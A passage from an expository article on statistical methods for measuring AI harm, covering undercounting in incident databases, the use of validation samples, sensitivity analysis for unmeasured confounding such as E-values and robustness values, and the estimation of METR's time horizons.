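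The denominator also has errors, because the incidents come from many places but the miles include only California driving by cars with testing permits. Those miles fell from over 9 million to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024, according to the local news site SCVNews. They were back above 9 million a year later, according to California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* (2026). Cruise's suspension probably accounts for some of the drop. If operators also moved cars from testing to regular passenger service, the total excluded miles that those cars were still driving. The measured rate would then be too high at the end of the period, and the true fall in the rate would be larger than the measured one.

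Even the direction of the trend in the raw counts depends on how incidents are dated. When Abraham and colleagues dated incidents by when they happened, the expected number rose by 44% about every 37 months, but it declined when they used the dates the incidents were reported.

### Deepfakes, where no better record exists

Nobody has to report deepfakes to a regulator, so Abraham and colleagues could not repeat the comparison for them. Instead, they analysed 296 deepfake incidents that the AIID recorded between March 2017 and September 2025. Their model predicts each month's count from GitHub stars (a proxy for use), Google search interest (a proxy for media attention) and a smooth trend over time. "Excess risk" is how far the actual count is above or below the prediction.

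According to the change-point algorithm, excess risk moved from below its average to above it in March 2022 and stayed there for the remaining 43 months. The raw counts stayed near zero through 2022 and surged only in 2023. Abraham and colleagues see this gap as a success for the model, which seems to have detected the change before it was visible in the counts.

They tested the result by changing three settings:

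- the half-life of a star, which determines how quickly an old star loses its weight (6, 12 or 24 months)
- the dispersion, which is how much the monthly counts scatter beyond ordinary chance (0.5 to 2.0)
- the penalty, which determines how reluctant the algorithm is to add another change point (3.0 to 7.5)

A low period followed by a high one appears every time. The date, however, moves more than the summary of these checks suggests.

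| Settings | Reported date of the break |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, with a half-life of 24 months | March 2022 |
| Half-life of 6 or 12 months | February 2022 |
| Half-life of 24 months, rerun as a check | September 2021 |
| Penalty of 1.0, below the tested range | January 2023 |

Oddly, the rerun with a 24-month half-life doesn't reproduce the date from the main analysis. This may be partly because the algorithm again seems to have considered only every fifth month, which would make October 2021 and August 2022 the nearest alternatives to March 2022. At the lowest penalty in the table, the months from October 2021 to December 2022 look no riskier than the years before 2020, and the high period starts in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose sharply.

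That version of the analysis also finds that risk returned to about its average in February 2025, although the following eight months had 13.2 incidents a month, the most in the series. GitHub stars, the denominator, had grown so much that the incidents no longer seemed excessive. Abraham and colleagues leave open whether deepfakes had really become less risky relative to the number of tools, or whether stars had just grown faster than incidents.

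The paper links the break in March 2022 to the release of Roop and FaceFusion, two free face-swapping programs. But Roop appeared on GitHub in May 2023 and FaceFusion in August 2023, 14 and 17 months after the supposed break, so their release cannot explain it. According to the paper's own appendix, Roop set off a viral explosion in 2023. The two programs may well have contributed to the surge in the raw counts, but the early break needs another explanation. The model itself may have produced it. If incidents stayed rare for years and then jumped, a smooth trend would fit badly on both sides of the jump, and the misfit could look like an earlier change in risk.

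None of the three settings tests whether the proxies are valid. The model assumes that stars measure use, whatever the half-life. If people had started to switch from free programs to commercial face-swapping apps in 2022, use would have grown without any new stars, and the model would have shown a jump in risk at every half-life. Removing data sources one at a time from the ratio of incidents to usage doesn't test the proxies' validity either.

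The way the model scales use could also distort its estimates. Abraham and colleagues rescaled the star index to run from 10 to 100, so measured use can grow at most tenfold. If the weighted number of stars actually grew a hundredfold, the remaining factor of ten would have to appear elsewhere in the model, such as in the time trend or as higher risk.

Search interest is doubtful for a different reason: it may be a result of harm rather than a cause of reporting. In the model, a one-standard-deviation rise in search interest is associated with 88% more incidents, but the estimate is so imprecise (p = 0.121) that the true figure could be zero.

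A small amount of validation data would test the proxies better than any number of reruns. To test the proxy for use, a researcher could compare stars with actual downloads for a few of the programs. To test the proxy for attention, the researcher could take deepfake frauds that victims reported to the police in a month with heavy publicity and a month with little, and count how many from each month reached the AIID.

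### Correcting an estimate with a validation sample

The simplest correction uses validation data to estimate p in each year. The numbers in this example and the next are illustrative. Suppose a press-based database has 100 incidents in the first year and 150 in the second. A regulator has a complete record of harm events in one region. A researcher draws 400 events from that record for each year and checks whether the database includes them.

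| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents, all regions | 100 | 150 |
| Validation events looked up | 400 | 400 |
| Events found in the database | 20 | 36 |
| Estimated p | 5% | 9% |

Recorded incidents grew by a factor of 1.5, but p grew by a factor of 1.8, so harm events fell by about 17% (1.5/1.8 ≈ 0.83).

This estimate is very uncertain, though. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 1.50, mainly because the two values of p depend on only 20 and 36 matches. The researcher looked up 800 events, but p is so low that almost none of them matched. To narrow the interval, the researcher needs many more events from the regulator's record, not more incidents in the database.

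The researcher should also estimate p separately for minor and severe harms, because a region with more serious injuries will have a higher average p even if its journalists behave the same way as journalists elsewhere.

If the error is in the supposed cause instead of the outcome, analysts can use regression calibration. The idea is to learn from the validation cases what the true value tends to be at each value of the proxy, then to use that prediction wherever the true value is missing. It has four steps:

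1. In the validation sample, fit a regression that predicts the true value from the proxy and from any other variables in the main analysis.
2. Use this regression to predict the true value for every case.
3. Run the main analysis with the predictions in place of the proxy.
4. Widen the confidence interval to allow for the uncertainty in the first step, for example by repeating the whole procedure on many random resamples of the data.

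Suppose 200 hospitals report in a survey how often their staff use an AI assistant. Hospitals that report 1,000 more uses a month have 0.3 more harm events a month, with a standard error of 0.06. Forty of the hospitals also share their server logs. Among these, each additional 1,000 reported uses corresponds to only 500 additional logged uses on average, because many of the hospitals that reported the most use overestimated. The corrected effect is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 harm events per 1,000 actual uses, twice the original estimate.

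The 95% interval would be 0.36 to 0.84 if the 0.5 were known exactly, but it widens to 0.27 to 0.93 if the 0.5 has a standard error of 0.1. An analyst who skips the fourth step will report a corrected estimate with an interval that is too narrow.

Regression calibration requires the survey error to be unrelated to harm among hospitals with the same true use. The method would give wrong estimates if hospitals that had an accident underreported their use of the assistant. The survey errors at the 40 hospitals with logs must also resemble those at the other hospitals, which is doubtful if only well-run hospitals agree to share logs.

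The factor of 0.5 may not apply elsewhere, even where the errors are similar. With purely random errors, the factor equals the variance of true use divided by the variance of stated use. If true use and the error both have a standard deviation of 10, the factor is 100/(100 + 100), or 0.5. In another country where hospitals differ more, with a standard deviation of 20 in true use, the same errors give 400/(400 + 100), or 0.8. Dividing by 0.5 there would overstate the effect by 60%. A researcher who uses validation data from elsewhere should therefore take only the size of the error from it and recalculate the factor.

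### Reporting rules that could supply a sample

A legal duty to report is useful for validation if it applies regardless of press coverage and researchers can see the individual reports. The best current source is probably the Standing General Order of the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which Mengesha and colleagues used for their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), a comparison of automated driving systems (ADS) with human drivers, notes that the incident files are public. They cover the whole country and include crashes involving driver assistance, so they match what the AIID collects much better than California's list does.

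The crash reports still need cleaning before anyone can treat them as the truth. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), early reports can be incomplete or unverified, companies differ in how much they know about a crash, and several reports can describe the same crash. The files also lack an adequate measure of how much the cars drive, but researchers don't need one to estimate p, since the lookup needs only a list of crashes.

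California has closed some of the gaps in its own record. Under rules in force since 28 April 2026, collision reports follow the federal order, and companies must report collisions and miles for cars in regular service as well as in testing, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). Monthly reports began only in late August, so a usable series will take time. Collision counts from before and after April 2026 aren't comparable without adjustment, because the new rules changed which cars the record covers.

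Outside transport, reporting duties are newer and cover fewer events. Sidhu and colleagues list the deadlines in Article 73 of the EU's AI Act: 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for other serious incidents. The last group includes breaches of fundamental rights, such as discrimination, which the press often misses. A sample of these reports could provide the first real estimate of p for harms that are not publicly visible. It could not provide one for near misses, because the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes them.

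California's frontier AI law, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act defines these incidents the same way. Most events that meet the definition are so extreme that the laws may produce only a handful of reports. If three incidents were reported and the AIID had two of them, the 95% interval for p would run from 9% to 99%.

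A validation sample can't describe harms below the reporting threshold, wherever it is set. Voluntary channels could reach some of these harms, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) discusses how to combine such channels with threshold-based reporting. But the probability that a harm is reported voluntarily is also unknown, so an analyst can use voluntary records as a second incomplete database, and not as the truth.

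Mandatory reports could also help check existing database entries. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that voluntary databases usually lack sensitive information such as an agent's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. With such records for even a few hundred incidents, a researcher could estimate how often journalists blame an AI system for something caused by a person or an ordinary software fault.

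None of this is likely to help much with deepfakes. When someone makes a fake video with free software on their own computer, no provider has a duty to report it, so the better record would have to come from victims, through police files or banks' fraud claims.

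## How strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be

Better records can correct counting errors, but they can't establish causation. Suppose an analyst has a complete list of AI deployments and the harm each one did, and finds that highly automated deployments, in which the system acts without a person's approval, cause harm three times as often as the others. Automation may explain the difference. But careless companies may both automate more and skip other precautions, in which case carelessness is an unmeasured common cause, U. The analyst has no data on U but can still calculate how strong it would have to be to produce the whole association.

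### Cornfield's argument about smoking

The statistician Jerome Cornfield and his colleagues made the first formal calculation of this kind in 1959, according to *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (Fang, Mishra-Kalyani and colleagues, 2025). Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some sceptics suspected that an inherited trait caused both the smoking and the cancer.

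Suppose that smoking is harmless and that the trait multiplies the risk of cancer by b. If a share s₁ of smokers and a share s₀ of non-smokers have the trait, the risk ratio between smokers and non-smokers is

RR = (1 + s₁(b − 1)) / (1 + s₀(b − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed s₁/s₀, however large b is, so to explain a ninefold risk, the trait must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. The ratio also cannot exceed b, so the trait must multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. Nobody had found such a trait, and Cornfield and his colleagues concluded that a common cause could not account for the association.

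### The bias factor and the E-value

Cornfield's two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Write a for s₁/s₀. For given values of a and b, the risk ratio above is largest when every smoker has the trait (s₁ = 1), and it then equals

bias factor = ab / (a + b − 1).

If a and b are both 9, the bias factor is 81/17, or about 4.8. So after adjusting for a trait that only just met Cornfield's conditions, smokers would still have at least 1.9 times the risk of nonsmokers.

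Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele proved in 2016 that the same limit holds for a common cause with any number of values, or for several common causes taken together. For this general case, Peña (2022), in *Simple yet sharp sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounding*, defines the strength a as the largest factor by which any value of U is more common among the exposed than among the unexposed. The strength b is the largest ratio between the risks at two values of U when exposure is the same. The true risk ratio is then at least the observed one divided by the bias factor.

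VanderWeele and Ding later reduced this to a single number, the E-value, by assuming that a and b are equal. Setting both to E and the bias factor to the observed risk ratio gives

E² / (2E − 1) = RR, so E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1)).

For the ninefold risk of smokers, the E-value is about 17.5. If the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst takes its reciprocal first. (The formula in Xiang, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference*, leaves this step out. It would give 1.18 for a risk ratio of 0.94, although their table has the correct value, 1.32.)

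### A threefold risk from automation

For the illustrative threefold risk from automation, the E-value is 3 + √6, or 5.45. If careless companies are twice as common among highly automated deployments (a = 2) and carelessness quadruples the risk of harm (b = 4), the bias factor is 8/5 = 1.6. Automation still multiplies the risk by at least 3/1.6 = 1.875.

U can explain the association even if one of the two strengths is below 5.45, as long as the other is far enough above it. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* and Xiang and colleagues, however, both describe the E-value as a minimum for each strength.

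| How many times as common U is among highly automated deployments (a) | How many times U must multiply the risk of harm to explain RR = 3 (b) |
|---|---|
| 3 | No value is enough |
| 3.5 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 5.45 | 5.45 |
| 10 | 3.9 |

An analyst should also calculate an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. If the interval runs from 1.5 to 6, that E-value is only 2.4, so a much weaker common cause could make the data compatible with no effect.

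The bias factor describes the worst case. Suppose 40% of highly automated deployments and 20% of the others belong to careless companies, so that a is still 2. With b = 4, carelessness inflates the risk ratio by a factor of 2.2/1.6, or about 1.4, and the true ratio is about 2.2 rather than the worst-case 1.88. A common cause can also hide part of an effect. If companies automate mainly where mistakes are easy to contain, the true ratio is above 3, and a common cause of the same strength could make it as high as 4.8.

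### The proposal to measure automation risk

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, February 2026) is a theoretical paper that proposes this kind of analysis for incident data. It divides the expected loss from a decision into three factors: the probability that the system fails, the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, and the average severity of the harm. It predicts that failures are more likely to lead to harm as automation increases, and recommends using E-values and worst-case bounds to test how far other explanations could account for such a finding.

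The paper sets out what a credible study would need:

- more than 500 incidents from several sectors, with at least 75 from systems with little automation, to have a 90% chance of detecting a threefold difference
- experts who code the level of automation, with a kappa above 0.75 between them, instead of a keyword search
- losses in figures, on a scale that makes different kinds of harm comparable
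- denominators, meaning the population of deployments from which the incidents come

The second requirement alone would take a lot of work, because most incident databases, including the AIID, have no field for the level of automation at the time of failure.

Srivastava and Sah leave estimating the effect of automation to future work. In their example of an AI system that approves loans, they assume that 85% of failures lead to harm with high automation and 15% with low automation. Because these percentages are assumed, the resulting risk ratio of 5.7 and E-value of 10.8 are not evidence about real systems.

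Some designs depend less on measuring every common cause. For example, if a regulation requires human review above a certain transaction value, researchers could compare transactions just above the threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be similar except for the review, unless companies adjust transactions to stay below the threshold.

### Why a database of harms yields no risk ratio

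Denominators are the hardest requirement to meet with existing data. An incident database contains deployments that caused or nearly caused harm, but not the many that ran without trouble. Suppose the database has 300 incidents from highly automated deployments and 100 from the others. All three rows below fit those counts (figures are illustrative).

| Highly automated deployments | Other deployments | Incidents per 100 deployments | Risk ratio |
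|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 3 and 1 | 3 |
| 30,000 | 10,000 | 1 and 1 | 1 |
| 60,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 |

Dividing 300 by 100 gives a ratio of counts rather than risks, so it would be a mistake to calculate an E-value (5.45) from it. There is no association left to explain in the second row.

An analyst can solve this problem with a random sample of deployments instead of a full list, just as epidemiologists often compare people who have a disease with a sample of the population the patients came from. If a sample of 200 deployments contained 150 highly automated ones, the ratio of highly automated to other deployments in the population would be about 3 to 1, the same as among the incidents, and the estimated risk ratio would be 1. The sample has to come from the same population as the incidents, so a cloud provider's customers would be a poor comparison group for incidents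 from all over the world.

Even with a good sample, the risk ratio is based on recorded harm, and the E-value doesn't account for differences in reporting between the two groups.

### The robustness value

Many studies use a regression instead of a risk ratio, for example to estimate how many more harm events a company has for each additional task it automates. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett introduced the robustness value (RV) for such studies in 2020. It measures the strength of a common cause by the share it explains of the variation that the other variables in the regression leave unexplained.

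Let t be the estimate divided by its standard error, let df be the regression's degrees of freedom (roughly, the number of observations minus the number of estimated coefficients), and let f = |t|/√df. If U explains a share R_D of the remaining variation in the supposed cause and a share R_Y of that in the outcome, it can move the estimate to zero when

R_Y × R_D / (1 − R_D) ≥ f².

Setting both shares equal to RV and solving the equation gives

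RV = (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²) / 2.

With t = 4 and 400 degrees of freedom, f is 0.2 and the robustness value is 18%. With the same t and 10,000 degrees of freedom, the robustness value is only 3.9%. A large sample can make a small effect statistically significant, but a weak common cause can still explain it. The formula treats the observations as independent, which is doubtful for yearly series that all rise together.

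To judge whether 18% is a lot, an analyst can compare U with a measured variable. Suppose company size explains 3% of the remaining variation in automation and 5% of that in harm. A common cause of the same strength would remove about 20% of the estimate in the first example. One that explained three times as much of each, 9% and 15%, would remove about 61%. This comparison is useful only if the measured variables include some important ones. If none of them matters much for harm, a common cause three times as strong as any of them could still be weak.

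### Other bounds

Paul Rosenbaum's bounds apply to matched data, in which the analyst pairs each highly automated deployment with a similar but less automated one. The sensitivity parameter, Γ, is the largest factor by which U could make the odds of being highly automated differ within a pair. Suppose exactly one deployment did harm in each of 40 pairs, and in 30 of those pairs it was the highly automated one. The result is still statistically significant at the 5% level if Γ is 1.5, but not if it is 1.6. This is much less reassuring than an E-value of 5.45, partly because the bounds account for chance and partly because they allow U to determine almost perfectly which deployments do harm.

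Peña points out that no common cause could reach some of the limits given by Ding and VanderWeele's method. Peña's alternative uses two parameters, the highest and lowest probability of harm at any level of automation and any value of U. Suppose half of all deployments are highly automated, 3% of these and 1% of the others do harm, and the probability of harm always lies between 0.5% and 6%. The true risk ratio is then between 0.5 and 6.

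These limits always include 1, because the method places no restriction on how strongly U is related to automation. In simulations where the analyst knew the correct parameters, the limits were still tighter than Ding and VanderWeele's in 4% to 40% of cases, depending on the setting and on which end of the interval was compared. Peña suggests calculating both sets and using the tighter limits, if the analyst can defend the parameters for both methods.

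### The argument over E-values

John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum criticised the E-value in *Limitations and Misinterpretations of E-Values for Sensitivity Analyses of Observational Studies* (2019). One of their objections is that it simply transforms the effect estimate, so it rises whenever the risk ratio does and contains no information about actual common causes. Sander Greenland argued in a 2020 commentary against using the E-value to judge whether leftover confounding could plausibly explain an association. He has long favoured a full bias analysis, in which the analyst specifies how strong and how common the confounders are likely to be.

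VanderWeele, Maya Mathur and Ding replied to the first criticism in *Correcting Misinterpretations of the E-Value* (2019). They defended the E-value as a way to state how much confounding would be needed to explain an association. On this view, readers have to use what they know about the subject to judge whether that much confounding is plausible, so the same E-value may be reassuring in one study and worrying in another.

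Published studies do not always interpret E-values this cautiously. Xiang and colleagues describe a study of weight loss and back pain that reported E-values from 1.32 to 1.92 and called its results "moderately robust to unmeasured confounding". When they asked four language models about the same results, Claude answered that confounding was "highly likely" to explain the one with an E-value of 1.32, and the other three answered "possibly". Three of the models calculated all 11 E-values in the test correctly, and their answers mostly followed the size of the E-value. Language models can now produce an E-value and a fluent interpretation in seconds, which makes the critics' concern about automatic use more pressing.

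An E-value can also seem more reassuring than it should because readers tend to imagine a single common cause. Suppose four unrelated factors, such as inexperienced staff and pressure to launch early, are each twice as common among highly automated deployments and each double the risk of harm. Each can inflate the risk ratio by a factor of up to 4/3, and all four together by up to (4/3)⁴, or about 3.2. Four modest common causes could therefore explain the threefold risk, while a single one would need both ratios to be about 5.45 instead of 2.

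Critics are right that an E-value is not evidence against confounding, but it forces a sceptic to say how strong the suspected common cause would have to be, which a general warning in a limitations section does not. *Navigating Unmeasured Confounding in Quantitative Sociology* (Lin, Peña and Daoud, 2023) recommends that researchers work out what U might be when they design a study, instead of adding a sensitivity analysis at the end. For automation, this could mean deciding in advance to collect data on companies' safety records, because carelessness is an obvious candidate for U.

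### Negative controls and proxies for the common cause

Sometimes an analyst can find signs of U in the data by using two kinds of variable described in *Bias formulas for violations of proximal identification assumptions* (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2024). A negative control outcome is a variable that the supposed cause cannot affect, and a negative control exposure is a variable that cannot affect the outcome.

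For automation, the number of workplace accidents a company had before it used any AI could serve as a negative control outcome, because AI cannot have caused them. If companies that later automated heavily had more of these accidents, those companies must differ in some other way, and carelessness would be a plausible explanation. Automation that a company introduced after the study period could serve as a negative control exposure, since it cannot have caused earlier harm.

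Proximal inference uses both variables to correct the estimate as well as to detect a problem. In the simplest linear case, the analyst runs two regressions, one predicting harm and the other predicting earlier accidents. Both use automation during the study period and later automation as predictors. Suppose the regressions give these illustrative coefficients.

| | Coefficient of automation | Coefficient of later automation |
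|---|---|---|
| Harm events | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Earlier accidents | 1.0 | 0.4 |

Later automation cannot cause harm or earlier accidents, so both numbers in the last column are due to U. U therefore has 0.8/0.4 = 2 times as much effect on harm as on accidents. The association between automation and accidents, 1.0, must also be due to U, so U accounts for 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 of the association between automation and harm. The remaining 1.0 is the estimated effect of automation on harm, a third of the uncorrected figure.

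This is a remarkable result, since nobody has measured U, but it depends on strong conditions. Ai and Shan (2025), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects with Unmeasured Confounding and Proxies*, describe the conditions on the proxies as critical but untestable:

- Among deployments with the same U, the same automation and the same measured characteristics, later automation must be unrelated to harm.
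- Among deployments with the same U and the same measured characteristics, earlier accidents must be unrelated to automation, whether current or later.
- The proxies must vary enough to capture U. If U has five categories, for example, the negative control exposure needs at least five.

Both proxies must also be related to U, and U and the measured variables together must include every common cause of automation and harm.

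Ai and Shan suggest using variables from after the outcome as negative control exposures, because the future cannot affect the past. They cite a study of air pollution and hospital admissions that used pollution measured after the admissions. This makes sense for pollution, since hospital admissions don't affect later pollution. But a company may well reduce automation after a serious incident. Later automation would then depend on harm, and the first condition would fail.

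Cobzaru and colleagues calculate the bias that results when other conditions fail in a linear model. In their medical example, a heart procedure, researchers used early measurements of patients' health as proxies. Doctors' training may affect both the choice of procedure and survival but be unrelated to those measurements. The correction then misses this common cause, and the remaining bias is proportional to its effect on survival. For AI, a similar gap would arise if pressure from investors led companies to automate and to cut corners but was unrelated to their earlier accidents.

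If the two proxies share a second cause that has nothing to do with automation or harm, the corrected estimate can be more or less biased than the uncorrected one, and the bias has no upper limit because the calculation above involves division. If such a cause reduced the 0.4 in the table to 0.1 and left the other coefficients unchanged, the ratio would be 8 and the estimated effect would be 3.0 − 8 × 1.0 = −5.0, so automation would appear to prevent harm.

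An analyst with only one proxy for U can still tighten the bounds on how many people an exposure helps or harms. Peña (2023) derives these bounds in *Bounding the probabilities of benefit and harm through sensitivity parameters and proxies*, assuming that U and its proxy each have two values and that the proxy's errors are non-differential.

### A test against an experiment

Analysts rarely learn whether their sensitivity analysis was right. Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, could check because Microsoft released a Windows feature in two ways at once in December 2022. Microsoft switched the feature on for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. In a separate sample of about 445,000 devices, 4.5% had the feature because their users had chosen to turn it on. Young and Dillon tried to recover the experimental results from the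 second sample, using data on the devices and how people used them.

The study used two measures of device performance, whose details are confidential. The feature was meant to change the first, the targeted outcome. It also had a slight, unintended effect on the second, a general measure.

| | General outcome | Targeted outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental result | Rise of about 0.03 standard deviations | Fall of 43% |
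| Best estimate from users' own choices | Matches the experiment | Fall of 54% |
| Robustness value | 1.31% | 74.8% |

The robustness values come from an extension of Cinelli and Hazlett's method to flexible models. They are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5 between U's effects on the feature's adoption and on the outcome. An analyst who relied on these values would have trusted the wrong estimate instead of the correct one.

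This happened because the robustness value measures how hard it is to move an estimate to zero. Even a weak common cause could cancel the small effect on the general outcome, although apparently none did. Almost nothing could cancel the very large effect on the targeted outcome, but the estimate of that effect can still be wrong by a quarter. The sensitivity analysis correctly showed that the feature strongly reduces the targeted outcome, but it would have misled someone who needed to know whether the reduction justified the feature's cost.

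Young and Dillon therefore recommend testing estimates against values besides zero, such as the effect at which a treatment pays for itself. This is good advice, but following it would not have revealed this error. By a rough calculation, a common cause would still have had to explain at least 15% of the remaining variation in both adoption and the targeted outcome to move the estimate from 54% to 43%. Total device usage, the strongest measured variable for the general outcome, explains only 2.3% of that outcome and 1.3% of adoption.

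The result also depends strongly on the assumed correlation. A common cause as strong as device usage could cancel the effect on the general outcome if the correlation were 0.5, but would remove only about a quarter of the effect if it were about 0.1, as it is for device usage itself.

A better warning sign was that the measured variables predicted the targeted outcome poorly. Among devices with the feature, the prediction model scored 0.54 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the general outcome, the variables explained about 13% of the variation. Adjusting for variables that predict an outcome this poorly can't remove much bias. Poor prediction doesn't prove that a common cause is missing, though, since the outcome may just be hard to predict.

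Young and Dillon compared devices without the feature in the two samples and found no detectable difference in either outcome. This was falsely reassuring, because the experiment included only devices whose users had not turned the feature on. The check therefore compared two groups of non-adopters and could not show whether adopters differed from them.

The problem seems to lie with the adopters. In the raw figures, 98.6% of devices without the feature had the targeted outcome in both samples. Among devices with the feature, 60.1% had the outcome in the experiment, compared with 45.4% where users had chosen the feature. Young and Dillon suspect an unmeasured common cause. Another possibility is that adopters responded more strongly to the feature, or were affected more because they had used it for longer. In that case, the 54% estimate could be roughly right for people who chose the feature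 but wrong for everyone else.

An E-value can depend on how the analyst defines the outcome. With the same figures, comparing how often adopters and non-adopters have the targeted outcome gives a risk ratio of 0.46 and an E-value of about 3.8. Comparing how often they lack it gives a risk ratio of 39 and an E-value of about 78. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the strength of U on different scales. An analyst should therefore decide before seeing the results whether to count deployments that did harm or deployments that did no harm.

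Sensitivity analysis sometimes identifies the right estimates to distrust. In data from a US job-training programme that researchers have reanalysed since 1986, the estimates that looked most fragile were also among the most biased. The ranking of effects may also be more reliable than their estimated sizes. In the Windows data, the estimates from users' choices overstated the effect in every group of devices but ranked the groups by effect size in the same order as the experiment did.

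### When people choose whether to join an experiment

Random assignment removes common causes of treatment and outcome, but it does not determine who takes part. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when measuring how much AI helps programmers.

METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomized trial in which 16 experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to save them time and still believed afterwards that it had, so a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong.

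In 2026 METR reported that selection had become a serious problem in its follow-up work. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and some participants held back tasks they would not want to do without it. AI probably helps most with these people and tasks. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, so that it saves 20% on average. If developers hold back 20 of those 40 tasks, the experiment will show a saving of only 12.5%.

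An E-value would not capture bias from missing tasks, because the comparison within the experiment is still fair. The relevant sensitivity parameters are the share of tasks missing and the effect of AI on them. If developers in the 2025 trial had held back one task in five (a hypothetical share), AI would have had to save 76% of the time on those tasks to cancel the 19% slowdown on the rest. If they had held back half, a 19% time saving on those tasks would have been enough.

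## Measurement error in benchmark scores and time horizons

A sensitivity analysis for common causes assumes that the analyst has measured the supposed cause and the outcome correctly, but capability scores are rough measurements. How much their errors matter depends mainly on whether the errors are random, the same for every system, or larger for more capable systems.

### Random error in a cause and in an outcome

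Suppose an outcome Y rises by b for each point of a system's true ability X, apart from random variation. The analyst doesn't know X and uses a benchmark score W = X + e, where e is random error unrelated to X and Y. The slope of a regression line is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of the supposed cause. The error leaves the covariance unchanged, but it adds its own variance to the denominator:

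estimated slope = b × var(X) / (var(X) + var(e)).

The estimated slope is the true slope multiplied by the reliability of the score, λ, which is the share of the variance in scores that comes from ability. If ability has a standard deviation of 10 points and the error one of 5, λ is 100/125 = 0.8, and a true slope of 2 comes out as 1.6. Statisticians call this attenuation. Testing more systems makes the estimate of 1.6 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 2.

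Random error in the outcome is less harmful. If the analyst observes V = Y + d, and d is unrelated to ability, the covariance with X and the variance of X stay the same. The estimated slope is still b on average, but its confidence interval is wider.

A correlation shrinks because of both errors:

corr(W, V) = corr(X, Y) × √(λ_X × λ_Y).

With a true correlation of 0.7 and reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the two proxies have a correlation of only 0.44.

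Neither rule holds for differential error. If journalists' greater interest in capable systems adds c recorded incidents for each point of ability, the slope is b + c instead of b. If the errors in the score and the outcome have a common cause, their covariance enters the slope's numerator, and the slope can be positive even when b is zero. An error that depends on ability can enlarge the slope too. On a nearly saturated benchmark, for example, the score may rise by only half a point for each point of ability, which doubles the slope from 2 to 4.

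### How METR fits a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon. METR's current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people between a second and 30 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR hires skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. When a task has no reliable times, METR usually uses an expert's estimate instead. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

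The AI system then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. The curve has a simple form:

odds of success = (h / t)^β,

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. With a horizon of 2 hours and β = 1, the system has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one.

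The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope, so it depends heavily on the slope. If the 50% horizon is 2 hours, the 80% horizon is 30 minutes when β is 1 and 7.5 minutes when β is 0.5. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) concedes that two parameters cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A system that gets better at very hard tasks can therefore end up with a lower 80% horizon.

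The 50% horizon has a similar oddity, which METR (2026) described in March. It can fall when a system does better on short tasks. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, which then crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the system's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

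The formula also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data on 26 systems with a flexible curve and found that difficulty hardly increases between about 2 and 30 minutes and rises steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their two models predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the baseline did on all 12 of their measures, and most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

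They also estimated each system's ability without converting it into minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly match the horizons from the standard method. METR's chart may therefore track ability well even where its minutes are misleading.

Estimating a time horizon more precisely requires more tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task add little information. When one system attempts a task several times, the attempts all succeed or all fail in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if all attempts were independent.

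### What noisy task times do

The human times are on the horizontal axis of the fit, so random errors in them flatten the curve, as in a linear regression. For a system whose horizon is well above the average task length, the flatter curve crosses 50% at too long a time.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Measure task length in doublings. Let μ be the average length on this scale, h the system's true horizon, and w a task's recorded length. Recorded lengths contain errors, so a task with an unusually long recorded time is probably somewhat shorter than that. If the recorded lengths have reliability λ, the best guess of the true length is μ + λ(w − μ). The system succeeds half the time where this guess equals h, so the fitted horizon is at

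w = μ + (h − μ) / λ.

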